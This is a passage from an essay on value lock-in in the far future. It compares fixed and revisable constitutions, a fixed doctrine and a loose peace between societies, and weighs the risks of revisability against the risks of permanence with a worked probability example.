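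A peace of this kind excludes fewer people than a liberal constitution does, and it suits a galaxy in which star systems are easy to defend, because the peace would hold without a police force. But it does little for the daughter who wants to leave the colony. It also involves lock-in. One example of lock-in from Finnveden and colleagues is a future in which separate groups set off into space in different directions and can never coordinate again. If one group then did something terrible, the others might never be able to stop it.

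### Four arrangements compared

The table compares four ways of organising a future with many societies.

| Arrangement | What is fixed | Who can change it | What a change takes | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed doctrine | One view of the good life | Nobody | A successful revolt | Nobody |
| Fixed constitution | Rights and elections | Nobody, though voters control ordinary laws | A successful revolt | People can leave their community but not the order |
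| Revisable constitution | Nothing permanently | A large majority | Years of campaigning | As above, and whole communities if the rules allow it |
| Loose peace | Borders and a ban on attacks | Each society at home, nearly all of them together for the peace itself | Little at home, a worldwide agreement for the peace | Whole societies, but individuals only if their own society lets them |

The parents in the colony would prefer the loose peace. A revisable constitution would let them campaign for an exemption from the lessons, which they might have no hope of getting under a fixed one. Their daughter would probably prefer either constitution to the loose peace. Under a fixed doctrine, the outcome for both the parents and the daughter would depend on whether the founders happened to share the colony's faith.

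A fixed constitution is like a fixed doctrine in that nobody can change the core of either except by revolt, but the constitution fixes much less. Suppose 1,000 sets of values might guide a society. A doctrine allows only one of them, while a liberal constitution might allow the 700 whose followers can live with open debate.

### In what sense the charge holds

Whether 700 out of 1,000 counts as a lock-in depends partly on the definition. MacAskill's definition, which Reason quotes, covers an event that makes "a single value system, or set of value systems" persist for an extremely long time, so a permanent variety of value systems could qualify. For Finnveden and colleagues, global value lock-in occurs when the set of values that powerful groups might hold has become much smaller, and 700 may not be small enough. According to *what is lock in*, Riedel had earlier defined lock-in as requiring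 a single decision-making agency with stable values at the highest level in the world. A federation with no such agency would not count as a lock-in under that definition.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* distinguishes the lock-in of values, institutions and the distribution of resources, which is more helpful than arguing over one definition. A liberal constitution that nobody could amend, enforced by AI guardians, would lock in institutions. It would also lock in the value of openness, at least as a rule that everyone had to obey, but most other values could still change. The charge of lock-in is therefore true of such a constitution, although this lock-in would be much milder than a tyranny.

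The charge that lasting liberal pluralism is itself a lock-in mostly fails against a revisable constitution, even one that lasts a million years. If each generation could abolish elections and chose to keep them, liberalism would have lasted without anyone locking it in. But the choice would have to be real, and Forethought warns that a minimal set of shared norms could gradually lead to a much fuller lock-in. A rule that protected debate might lead to an office that decided which schools taught debate properly, and eventually to a population that couldn't imagine any alternative.

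A constitution that people can abolish also leaves them exposed to the danger in the lock-in paradox. Suppose that in each century there is a 0.1% chance that a majority votes away its freedom for good. The risk is about 10% over 10,000 years and 63% over 100,000. Now suppose the founders make the constitution permanent, with a 20% chance that it contains a terrible mistake. If the two disasters are equally bad, the revisable constitution is safer over periods shorter than about 22,000 years, and the permanent one is safer over longer periods.

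A society could get some of the benefits of both flexibility and permanence by keeping its constitution revisable at first and entrenching parts of it as people became surer of them. Goldstein and Salib already want to entrench some rules about AI voters. But people would then have to decide how sure they needed to be before making a change their descendants couldn't undo, which is also the hardest decision in Ord's long reflection.
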